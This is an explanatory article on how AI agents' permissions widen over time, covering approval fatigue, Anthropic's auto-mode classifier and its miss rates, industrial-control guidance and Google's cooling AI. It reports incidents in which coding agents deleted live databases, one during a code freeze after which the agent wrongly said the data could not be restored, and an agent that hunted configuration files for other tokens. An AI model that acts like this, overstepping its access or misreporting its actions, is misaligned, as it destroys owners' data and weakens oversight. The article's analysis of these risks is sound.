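# Step-by-step expansion of AI permissions into critical infrastructure and decision-making

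## What an AI permission is

An AI permission is what an organisation or a person allows an AI system to do. It covers which resources the system may read or change, within what limits, for how long and with whose approval. Permissions hardly mattered for the first chatbots, which drafted text for a person to send, or for early coding assistants, which suggested lines for a programmer to accept or reject. Organisations now let some AI systems change software, move money, operate equipment and support military decisions. Many granted these permissions gradually, by extending earlier ones. Each extension is a step, whether someone approves it or simply allows it to happen.

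"More powerful" and "more autonomous" describe different changes to an AI system, and either can happen without the other, but people often use the phrases interchangeably when they discuss these steps.

### Agent, capability, autonomy and reach

Researchers have used the word "agent" in incompatible ways since the 1970s, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, show that the leading companies still do. OpenAI defines agents by their ability to do tasks independently for someone, while Anthropic defines them by a language model's control over its own process and tool use. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, look for what definitions share and describe an agent as software, built around one or more AI models, that operates in an environment and takes actions there. Actions are what matter for permissions, so "agent" here means an AI system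 that takes actions through software tools instead of only producing text for a person to use.

A tool is a function that the agent can call. The language model inside the agent produces only text, but some of that text is a request that names a function ("create work order") and supplies the details (pump 4, new seal). A surrounding program reads the request, runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. The owner can set limits in the surrounding program, which can refuse any request the model produces.

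Telling a model what its job is restricts it much less than a check outside the model does. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, the independent researcher Shajari (2026) gives the example of a general-purpose model instructed to act as a research analyst. The model may still be able to construct a valid order to a broker. The instructions influence what it is likely to propose, but the outside check stops the order at the point where it would take effect. The model's ability to construct the order is a capability, meaning something a system can do if nothing stops it, whether or not anyone allows it.

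An AI agent's capability can change while its permissions stay the same. For example, if a supplier replaces the model behind an agent, the agent may keep its account and limits but be able to write working database code that the old model could not. It is more familiar for an owner to expand an agent's permissions without changing its capability, such as by letting it read a second mailbox.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving or directing each action. Feng and colleagues treat it as a developer's choice and give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. If it runs in the background all day and processes large volumes of sums unsupervised, it has high autonomy even though it can affect almost nothing. An agent with many tools can have less autonomy if it stops to ask its user before continuing. Permission and autonomy overlap because a rule about who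 must approve what is part of a permission, but that rule only limits how much autonomy the agent can have. A clerk who is allowed to give an agent fifty invoices at once may still give it one at a time and check each result. If the clerk starts handing over the whole batch, the agent's autonomy increases while its permission stays the same.

Of these terms, effective reach is the most likely to surprise an owner. It is everything a system can affect, including through connected systems and inherited credentials. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, points out that an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. If the agent can also open those links, read access to one mailbox amounts to control of every account that sends its resets there. Reach can also grow while the agent's model, permission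 and supervision stay the same. Suppose an agent may write files to a shared folder, and months later another team sets up a server that runs every script it finds in that folder. The agent can now run programs on that server.

### The dimensions of a permission

Shajari represents an agent's authority as a list of eleven components and says the list is not exhaustive. Seven dimensions, drawn partly from that list, are enough for most purposes: read or write access, the resources covered, size limits, reversibility, human approval, duration, and the right to delegate.

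Read access lets an agent look at records. Write access lets it create, alter or delete them, or send commands to a machine. Reading is usually safer, but it exposes whatever the records contain. It also lets attackers influence the agent, because text planted in an email becomes part of the input from which the model produces its next action. Shi and colleagues trace a wide range of attacks to the mismatch between a fixed permission and an agent whose trustworthiness varies with what it has just read. So it matters a good deal which resources a permission covers, since "read access to email" can mean one mailbox or the whole company's mail.

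Size limits cap the amount at stake, most often per action. A trading agent in Shajari's examples may place orders of up to 10,000 dollars each. With no limit on the number of orders, a hundred of them could total a million dollars. An exposure budget instead sets a fixed limit on total possible loss, and the organisation deducts each permission or action from that budget before allowing it.

An owner can base a permission's terms on whether the actions it covers can be reversed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes reversible actions, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry, from irreversible ones, such as sending the email, deleting the database or executing a trade, and recommends stricter controls on the second group. An action is irreversible if nobody can fully undo its harm by cancelling, restoring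 or compensating. Whether an action is irreversible depends partly on the circumstances. Deleting a database is a disaster if there is no backup, but only a nuisance if yesterday's backup works.

The OECD's scale of human approval, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, has four levels. At the first, the system only makes recommendations. At the second, it proposes an action and proceeds if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person steps in, and at the fourth, it acts with no person involved. Required approval is the most common example of a gate, a condition that must hold before an organisation extends a permission or before an action takes effect.

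A permission's duration is easy to forget because, on the day of approval, a permission with no end date looks the same as one that expires within days. Authorisations can also remain in force after the circumstances that justified them have changed. Shajari repeats a case from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, in which a procurement agent is authorised to make a purchase, the user then lowers the spending limit, and the purchase still goes ahead under the old authorisation.

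An agent with the right to delegate may pass work, and access with it, to another agent. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a small misreading of the original intent can pass unchecked to the last agent. An owner who allows delegation therefore has to decide how much of the first agent's access the second one receives, and whether the second may delegate in turn.

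### Why some permissions cannot be ranked

When permissions vary in several dimensions, it is often impossible to say which of two is larger. In Shajari's formal definition, permission *A* sits below permission *B*, written *A* ≼ *B*, when *A* is no more permissive than *B* in any dimension, so *B* allows every request that *A* allows. But if *A* is more permissive in one dimension and *B* in another, neither sits below the other. Mathematicians call an ordering that can leave pairs unranked in this way a partial order.

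Suppose an agent that buys spare parts may place orders of up to $5,000, each approved by a supervisor. A new permission instead lets it place orders of up to $500 without approval. The agent can now place a $200 order when no supervisor is available, but it can no longer place a $3,000 order, even with a supervisor's approval.

The cap fell by 90 per cent, so a manager could truthfully report that the permission had been tightened. But it was also loosened, because the old rule required a signature before any money left the company, and forty unapproved orders in one night now come to 20,000 dollars. To express the change as a single figure, someone has to decide how many dollars of limit a signature is worth, which depends on what they think might go wrong. How an organisation can keep track of such changes depends on its gates.

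### Scales of automation and autonomy

The US aviation regulator's design standard, FAA's *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a device or system independently doing what a person used to do. Engineers have tried for decades to place the division of work between people and machines on a single scale. The best-known scale comes from work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles and has ten levels, set out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer carries out the action it has selected if the person approves. One level higher, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a short time. At the top, it decides and acts without consulting the person.

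*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces the single scale of automation with four, one each for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can therefore be almost fully automatic in its analysis and entirely manual in its action, as many advisory systems are.

The recent proposals for AI agents mostly go back to one line. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the car industry's levels of driving automation in 2025, as Lassiter and Bent recount. Feng and colleagues, in the same year, built five levels around the role of the user. In their running example the model, the tools and the request (explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) stay the same throughout:

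- At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work while the agent suggests search terms or completes code.
- At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The two divide the plan between them, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for preferences and expertise while it leads the work.
- At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent comes back only for things like a password, a sign-off on a consequential action or an obstacle it cannot get past.
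- At level 5 the user is an observer, with activity logs to read and an emergency off-switch.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the scale's five levels and attaches stricter controls to the higher ones.

A scale like this describes well who has to be involved before an action happens, but it leaves out the resources covered, the action's size, reversibility and duration, and the right to delegate. The unsupervised calculator belongs at level 5, and an agent that can empty a bank account after one click of approval belongs at level 4, although the agent is surely more dangerous in the hands of a careless user. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They conclude that an agent that earns revenue on its own and one that does so after a simple approval carry similar risks despite their different levels.

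The older models are also questioned within human factors, the field they come from. In a reply to Kaber, the researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of types and levels may not describe what operators of complex systems actually do. That is a reason to treat a level as a description of the design and to find out separately how closely anyone is watching.

### Six steps at a water utility

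A hypothetical water utility adopts an AI assistant and, over time, lets it do six things. The assistant keeps its earlier permissions each time it gets a new one.

| Step | The assistant now… | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | drafts shift reports | Nothing yet: it produces text, which a person uses or discards |
| 2 | reads plant sensor history | Resources covered: read access to plant records |
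| 3 | files maintenance orders | Read access becomes write access, for one kind of record |
| 4 | writes and installs scripts on office systems | Resources covered: write access extends to software. Duration too, since a script goes on running |
| 5 | recommends chemical doses | Resources covered: its output now bears on dosing, though a person approves and enters every dose |
| 6 | sets doses within limits without prior approval | Human approval goes, and size limits take its place. Write access extends to plant equipment |

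At step 1, operators paste in their notes and copy out the result, so the assistant is not yet an agent. It becomes one at step 2, when it starts to fetch records itself. A mistake at step 3 is easy to reverse until a technician has taken a working pump apart.

Step 4 probably does the most for effective reach. The scripts run with the credentials of whatever account installs them, and an office computer may hold an engineer's saved password for something more important. Step 5, taken alone, looks like a retreat. The assistant only advises, and on the scale of user roles it drops from somewhere near the top to the bottom. Yet what it advises on is the water that people drink, so the permissions at steps 4 and 5 are a pair that nobody can rank. Step 6 then removes the person who stood between the advice and the water. An operator can correct a bad setting in seconds but cannot call back water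 that has left the plant. (Industrial plants also have protective layers of their own, which may or may not catch the error.)

Before each step, the utility carries out a local review, which is a risk assessment of one system, one use or one change. The reviewer of step 4 looks at office computers and the reviewer of step 6 looks at dose limits. Even if both work carefully, neither has the job of estimating cumulative exposure, the loss that all the permissions in force could cause together, including through simultaneous failures. A single faulty model update could distort both the doses and the shift reports an operator would use to spot the wrong doses. That would be a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because of something they share, such as a model, supplier or trigger. The fallback, meaning the people, skills and equipment that can do the work if the assistant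 fails or the utility withdraws it, may also have weakened, since nobody has worked out a dose by hand for a year.

Suppose each of the six decisions was made for a sound reason and competently reviewed. How can the result still be indefensible?

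## Why users and organisations widen permissions

Each step in widening an AI's permissions usually has an ordinary cause, such as a user getting tired of clicking "approve" or an engineer reusing a credential already on the computer. Coding agents provide the best evidence of these causes because software engineers were the first to use agents at scale, and suppliers can log each approval, refusal and interruption. Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on the user's machine. Until August 2026, it stopped by default before each command or change to wait for the user's approval.

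### Tedious approval prompts

Approval prompts interrupt users, who accepted 93 per cent of them according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic says the result is "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports elsewhere that the average user spends 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so the interruptions add up.

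A high acceptance rate does not prove fatigue. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, even a perfectly attentive user will accept 97. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, but a plan contains much more to disagree with than a command to list files.

The company's experiment is better evidence. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so the overall rate may well understate how careful people are at work, but this does less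 to explain why the rate fell during a session.

Users who tire of approval prompts can write an allow-rule, which tells the agent to stop asking about a type of command. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. About 5 per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed everything that runs through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere the user can. Someone who wants to stop approving one harmless script can therefore give the agent as much access to the computer as they have themselves.

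### Trust built on past success

People stop reading prompts because of fatigue, and trust gives them a reason to switch the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed data on this, drawn from millions of interactions in Claude Code and on the public interface that other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could see only individual tool calls on the public interface. They sampled 998,481 of these calls and had Claude, Anthropic's own model, estimate how risky each one was and how much a human was involved.

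Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Because the growth was smooth across new model releases, Anthropic infers that better models cannot fully explain it, and suggests that experienced users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, as many new users arrived.

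Use of full auto-approval, which lets the agent run without manual approval, also rose with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose it in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 in over 40 per cent. The gradual rise is consistent with growing trust, but Anthropic acknowledges that some people may have wanted this setting all along and taken a while to change the default. The figures also cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

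Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent as they learn. Newcomers approve each action beforehand and so have little to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting fit this interpretation fairly well. The most common, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which users can hardly do without following the work. Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If experienced users are watching the outcome instead of each action, they may be using their attention better than newcomers who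 approve everything.

The data do not rule out that supervision is also decreasing. The researchers note that more interruptions could reflect harder tasks. Interruptions also protect only against harm that develops slowly enough for a person to notice. A user can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but not a deletion that finishes in seconds. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, but the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

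Anthropic was studying its own product and has a commercial interest in customers letting agents do more. Based partly on these findings, it advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action. Still, no outsider could have collected the same data, and the company acknowledges the main weaknesses. The data covered only its own customers over a few months, and Claude's labels tended to overstate how much people were involved.

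Independent evidence from the review of finished code is less comforting. Programmers propose changes to a shared project as "pull requests", which a reviewer can approve or send back. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents in public projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the earlier and later half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Between the first and last tenth, it rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most.

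Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become lenient. The agents' changes had not become smaller either, but they may have become better, in which case a sensible reviewer would approve more of them. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality. They favour habituation because comments fell along with refusals, but better code would also attract fewer comments. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half, which suggests that reviewers had a growing backlog.

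The gate therefore loosened, and nobody knows whether it loosened too far. Either way, people who see a run of good results check less. Whether those results justify the trust depends partly on the kinds of actions behind them. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions that Anthropic sampled on its public interface appeared irreversible, so users build nearly all of their trust on reversible actions.

### Replacing the approver with a classifier

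Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, which replaces the person in most approvals with a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions. According to Anthropic, the agent can search and read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without any check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

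The classifier makes a quick first pass that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower second pass that reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the tester experiment, so about 11 per cent would have got through, compared with 86 per cent under human approval. At those rates, a user could let the agent attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before as many got through as with human approval. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own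 modes, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

The classifier did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee had authorised, and the classifier missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misread something the user had said as consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The company concludes that auto mode is much better than having no checks, but arguably worse than reading each prompt carefully. It does not consider the classifier a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

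Replacing a human approver with a model changes the agent's permission even if the agent can reach the same files and commands. An action that used to need a person's consent now needs the model's judgement that what the user said earlier covers it and that no rule forbids it. On the OECD's scale of human approval, the agent moves from the second level to the third if the user is watching, and to the fourth if nobody is.

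Auto mode allows more than strict manual approval does. It cannot be ranked as more or less permissive than the arrangements many users had, because it suspends any allow-rule broad enough to run arbitrary programs. Commands that used to run without a check now go to the classifier, while others no longer wait for the user's approval.

The supplier also gains some control over permissions, because Anthropic can change which actions go ahead on its customers' machines by adjusting the classifier, without any customer making a decision. In the version that Anthropic's engineers described, the classifier was also a Claude model, so a weakness shared by both models could lead to a common-cause failure, in which the agent proposes a harmful action and the classifier passes it.

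### Leftover access and inherited credentials

People ask for access when they need it but rarely ask to have it removed afterwards. A user may write an allow-rule for one afternoon's work and then forget it. Auto mode suspends the rule but leaves it in the settings file, so it applies again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

Agents can also inherit access that nobody meant to give them. An agent on a user's computer can often act with the user's credentials, such as the passwords, keys and tokens that identify the user to other systems. Unless those systems have another way to distinguish the agent from the user, they treat them as the same. Agents have damaged several live systems through such access, or because older design decisions left live data within their reach.

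In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a platform that lets people create software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The agent then generated a message that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

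The freeze did not stop the command, because the agent could still reach the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent in development had deleted live data and that this should never have been possible. Thom writes in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that Replit originally chose to use one database for both development and live use, which made changes simpler. With a shared database, an agent with access to a practice project gains access to real records as soon as someone adds them, without anyone having to approve it. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, added that Replit had no planning-only mode, so the agent could do damage even during a discussion. Within days, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development and live databases.

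An old credential led to the loss of live data at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, using a Claude model, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database, which disappeared in about nine seconds along with the backups attached to it. The disruption lasted 30 hours. The company's founder described the incident publicly (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and ABC News later reported it (Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

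Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The agent had found a long-lived Railway access token on the user's machine, and the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but the steps for creating one did not make the right choice obvious, and the easiest route gave more access than the work needed.

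Creating that token made the damage possible. It must have seemed harmless at the time, since nobody planned to use the extra access. The agent's task later covered only the test copy, but the agent could reach the whole account. An older decision at Railway made matters worse. Deletions through its website took effect after 48 hours, while deletions through its programming interface were immediate.

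Crane blamed the lack of any confirmation step, and Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions. Both descriptions seem accurate. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men making contact and has since added the delay to the programming interface.

Anthropic's engineers have seen similar behaviour in-house. In one example Anthropic gives, adapted from its incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching the computer's configuration files for other tokens. An unused token on a computer is therefore less safe once an agent works there than when only people did.

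Amazon and the Financial Times gave different accounts of a disruption at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let AI coding tools make changes with an operator's permissions and without mandatory review by a colleague. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the report attributed a 13-hour outage to one of these tools. Amazon blamed user error. It said that a misconfigured role (the set of permissions under which someone works) had affected one service in one region, and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. The Stack reported Amazon's explanation that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

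The agent still matters even if Amazon is right about the fault. An engineer can hold excessive permissions for years without using most of them, whereas an agent that inherits them may try the unused ones on its first difficult task. After the disruption, Amazon required peer review for access to production systems.

### Competitive pressure and product defaults

Approving every step takes more of a user's time as agents work faster. If a developer runs ten agents at once and each asks for approval every two minutes, the developer gets a prompt every twelve seconds and can do little else. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes human approval as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

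Anthropic says its business customers who use auto mode deliver about 25 per cent more pull requests. The most productive teams may have been the first to adopt it, so the mode may account for less than that. Still, a manager who believes the figure has a reason to stop requiring approvals before a competitor does. At Nuro, a customer included in Anthropic's announcement, agents now work overnight and engineers review the finished code in the morning.

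The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode for a different reason. Its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were starting to turn the checks off entirely, and it wanted to stop them. This is probably the best argument for extending permissions in moderate, deliberate steps, because an organisation that insists on a rule its staff evade may end up with less control than one that offers a looser rule. Competition can also improve the checks. In a test that Anthropic commissioned and used to promote auto mode, none of 720 attempts to hijack its latest agents through planted text succeeded, compared with 5.83 per cent for a similar mode from OpenAI.

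Nobody seems to have measured how much competition alone widens permissions. The evidence is mostly testimony, much of it from a supplier's marketing. Days after losing his database, Crane told Leib that he would still use AI every day and that "you'd be stupid not to", although he did not think people fully understood the risks.

The supplier has already made the decision for the user at many steps. A default setting is the most common form of the developer's choice of autonomy that Feng and colleagues describe, and it applies to everyone who never opens the settings.

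On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, except where users or administrators had chosen another setting. New users now start by giving the agent a degree of freedom that earlier users had to opt into. On 22 October the company said it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, although its published test data cover only Claude Code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. To follow that advice under the new default, a user has to recognise that a task is high-stakes and change the setting before the agent starts.

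## From advice to control in power, water and computing systems

Software that runs pumps, turbines and circuit breakers can make permanent physical changes, whereas a database deleted by a coding agent can often be restored. Companies that own such equipment have often used AI for advice first. Letting it operate the equipment is a later and riskier step.

A system advises if its output changes nothing until a person acts on it, and controls if its output takes effect unless something stops it. One way to tell which it does is to check what happens when nobody in the control room acts. The water utility's assistant moved from advice to control between steps 5 and 6, when it went from recommending chemical doses to setting them.

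### Where AI sits in an industrial plant

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. Information technology (IT) handles a company's records, email and business software. OT often includes old equipment and has to respond within strict time limits, and its failures can injure people. The widely accepted Purdue Model arranges OT and IT in levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5.

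CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the model to show where AI fits. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with eight other security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their table, condensed here, lists both established and potential uses, so it does not show how common any of them are.

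| Level | What is there | What AI may do there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Nothing directly: the devices supply data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers, each regulating one process or machine | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operators' screens for one process | Predictive models look for early signs of faults and alert operators |
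| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the archive of plant data | Predictive models estimate when equipment will need maintenance, and AI recommends actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents help with business processes, and AI looks for threats and unusual patterns in plant and office data |

The agencies say that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. A predictive model learns from past readings to estimate something specific, such as when a pump will fail. There is good reason to keep language models further from the equipment, because they can produce any text, which is harder for a plant to check than a single number against a limit.

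A Purdue level describes where software runs, not what it can affect. If an operator reads a language model's recommendation on an office computer and types it into a control screen, the model has influenced level 2 without being connected to it. An agent on the office network with a saved password could reach level 2 without the operator.

Computers controlled industrial equipment long before anyone applied machine learning to it. Conventional controllers follow rules that an engineer wrote and can read. An engineer may be unable to explain why a learned model selected a setting, which makes it harder to predict when the model will select a bad one.

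### The agencies' guidance

The guidance has four principles:

- Understand AI: learn its particular risks and train staff to check its output.
- Consider its use in OT: decide whether the plant needs AI, since an established technique may do the job, and find out what suppliers have built into their products.
- Establish governance and assurance: settle who is responsible for what, and test a system on separate equipment before moving it to the live plant.
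- Embed oversight and failsafes: monitor the system, and plan how to bypass or replace it when it fails.

Several of the agencies' warnings are about problems that appear only after approval. A model can become less accurate as conditions move away from those in its training data, which engineers call drift. If a utility replaces its pumps, for example, a model trained on the old ones may misjudge the new ones. Staff who rely heavily on AI may also lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The agencies therefore recommend training people to check the AI's output by other means, including separate sensors and their own observations.

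The agencies also say that AI can raise the risk of cascading failure through "tighter coupling of actions". In a tightly coupled plant, one action leads directly to the next, so an error can spread before anyone can stop it. Having a person transfer a forecast from one system to another is slower, but it gives that person a chance to notice that the forecast is absurd.

The agencies' firmest judgement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. They say AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can fabricate plausible but false information. "Safety" here means physical safety, so the judgement doesn't rule out using a language model to draft a report or help schedule maintenance. But the agencies also worry that fabricated information will mislead the people making decisions, which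 can happen when a language model only gives advice.

CISA and its partners do not rule out AI control, but they tell operators to limit it where no person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI changes control logic, they recommend safety thresholds or separate sensor readings that prompt a person to step in. They also recommend that plants define when the system hands over to conventional automation or manual operation.

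Other recommendations cover how AI systems gain access to a plant. Plants should send data out of the OT network instead of giving an AI system a permanent way in, and they should log its actions under an identity separate from any person's. Suppliers increasingly build AI into industrial devices, so replacing a broken controller could give AI a new permission in the plant. Operators should therefore negotiate the right to disable the AI in these devices.

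The guidance is advisory, and the agencies let each plant set most of the numbers, such as how long an operator needs to check a recommendation. They also acknowledge that it is unclear whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google has published an unusually full account of how one system moved from giving advice to taking control. Data centres generate a lot of heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. The best settings for this equipment depend on the weather and on how the machines affect one another, so fixed rules and engineers' intuition often miss them.

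In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, described a system that advised data-centre managers. DeepMind's researchers had trained neural networks on data from thousands of sensors to predict a site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended setting would keep the site within operating limits. Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

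DeepMind reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent in live testing, which amounted to a 15 per cent reduction in PUE overhead, the energy used for everything except computing. At a site that uses 100 units of energy for computing and 20 for everything else, the saving would be 3 units out of 120, or 2.5 per cent of the total, which is still a lot of electricity at Google's scale.

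Two years later, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that the AI was directly controlling the cooling at several data centres. Operators had learned from its recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load across more equipment, but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. They wanted to know whether Google could make similar savings without the manual work. At least in the company's account, the people doing the manual step wanted to be rid of it, much like the programmers who switched off their approval prompts.

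Every five minutes, the new system reads the site's sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It sends the site the combination with the lowest predicted use that meets its safety constraints, and the local control system checks the settings again before applying them. A person approving every cycle would have to make 288 decisions a day. An owner who gets used to control at this speed cannot easily go back to a system that only recommends settings.

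Google built in eight safeguards:

- The AI estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- Two separate layers check the chosen action, one against the operators' list of constraints and the other against the local system's own limits.
- The site and the cloud-based AI stay in constant communication.
- Continuous monitoring looks for breaches of the safety constraints.
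- If the AI breaches one, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.
- The switch is gradual, to avoid sudden changes to the equipment.
- Conventional rules stand ready to run the cooling without the AI.
- A person can override the AI at any time.

The local check is probably the most valuable of these, because it sits outside the AI and can block an action however confident the AI is. But it cannot catch a poor choice that stays within the limits. People may also struggle to catch such choices, because much of the AI's benefit comes from settings they would not have tried, so a setting that surprises an experienced operator is no longer a clear sign of a fault. One operator, for example, found it "amazing" that the AI had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal.

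Energy efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline when direct control began, and around 30 per cent better nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to additional data, although other improvements over the same months could also have contributed to the rise shown in their graph. The 30 per cent is not directly comparable with the 40 per cent from 2016, because it is based on a different measure, energy per unit of cooling, and because Google had kept the AI to a narrower operating range for safety.

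Because of that narrower range, the AI may not simply have gained more permission. If the range excluded settings that operators used to approve, then neither the 2016 nor the 2018 permission includes the other, as with the parts-buying agent. But Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Once it does, the new permission will be larger in both respects, and each of the two steps will have had its own sensible justification.

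Google and DeepMind built this system and measured its results themselves. They later worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems, to try the approach on other companies' equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports live experiments at two facilities, with energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent. These figures give other owners a more conservative estimate of what they might expect. Cooling is also a fairly low-risk place to start, because a data centre that gets too warm can shut down servers.

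### AI in power, water and nuclear operations in 2026

Outside data centres, the public evidence shows AI being used much more for advice than for control. ERCOT, which runs the grid that carries about 90 per cent of Texas's electricity load, gives one of the clearer accounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). By August 2025 it had tools that forecast the charge in the state's batteries and the power use of large flexible customers, up to a week ahead. Staff use these forecasts to analyse problems, and the tools do not operate grid equipment.

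ERCOT was also developing a tool to find the causes of abnormal market prices. Its existing checks could miss some errors for over six months. It listed language models only as a potential tool, including for advising operators on when to cut off some customers in an emergency (load shedding). ERCOT said adoption had been slow partly because staff found the models hard to interpret.

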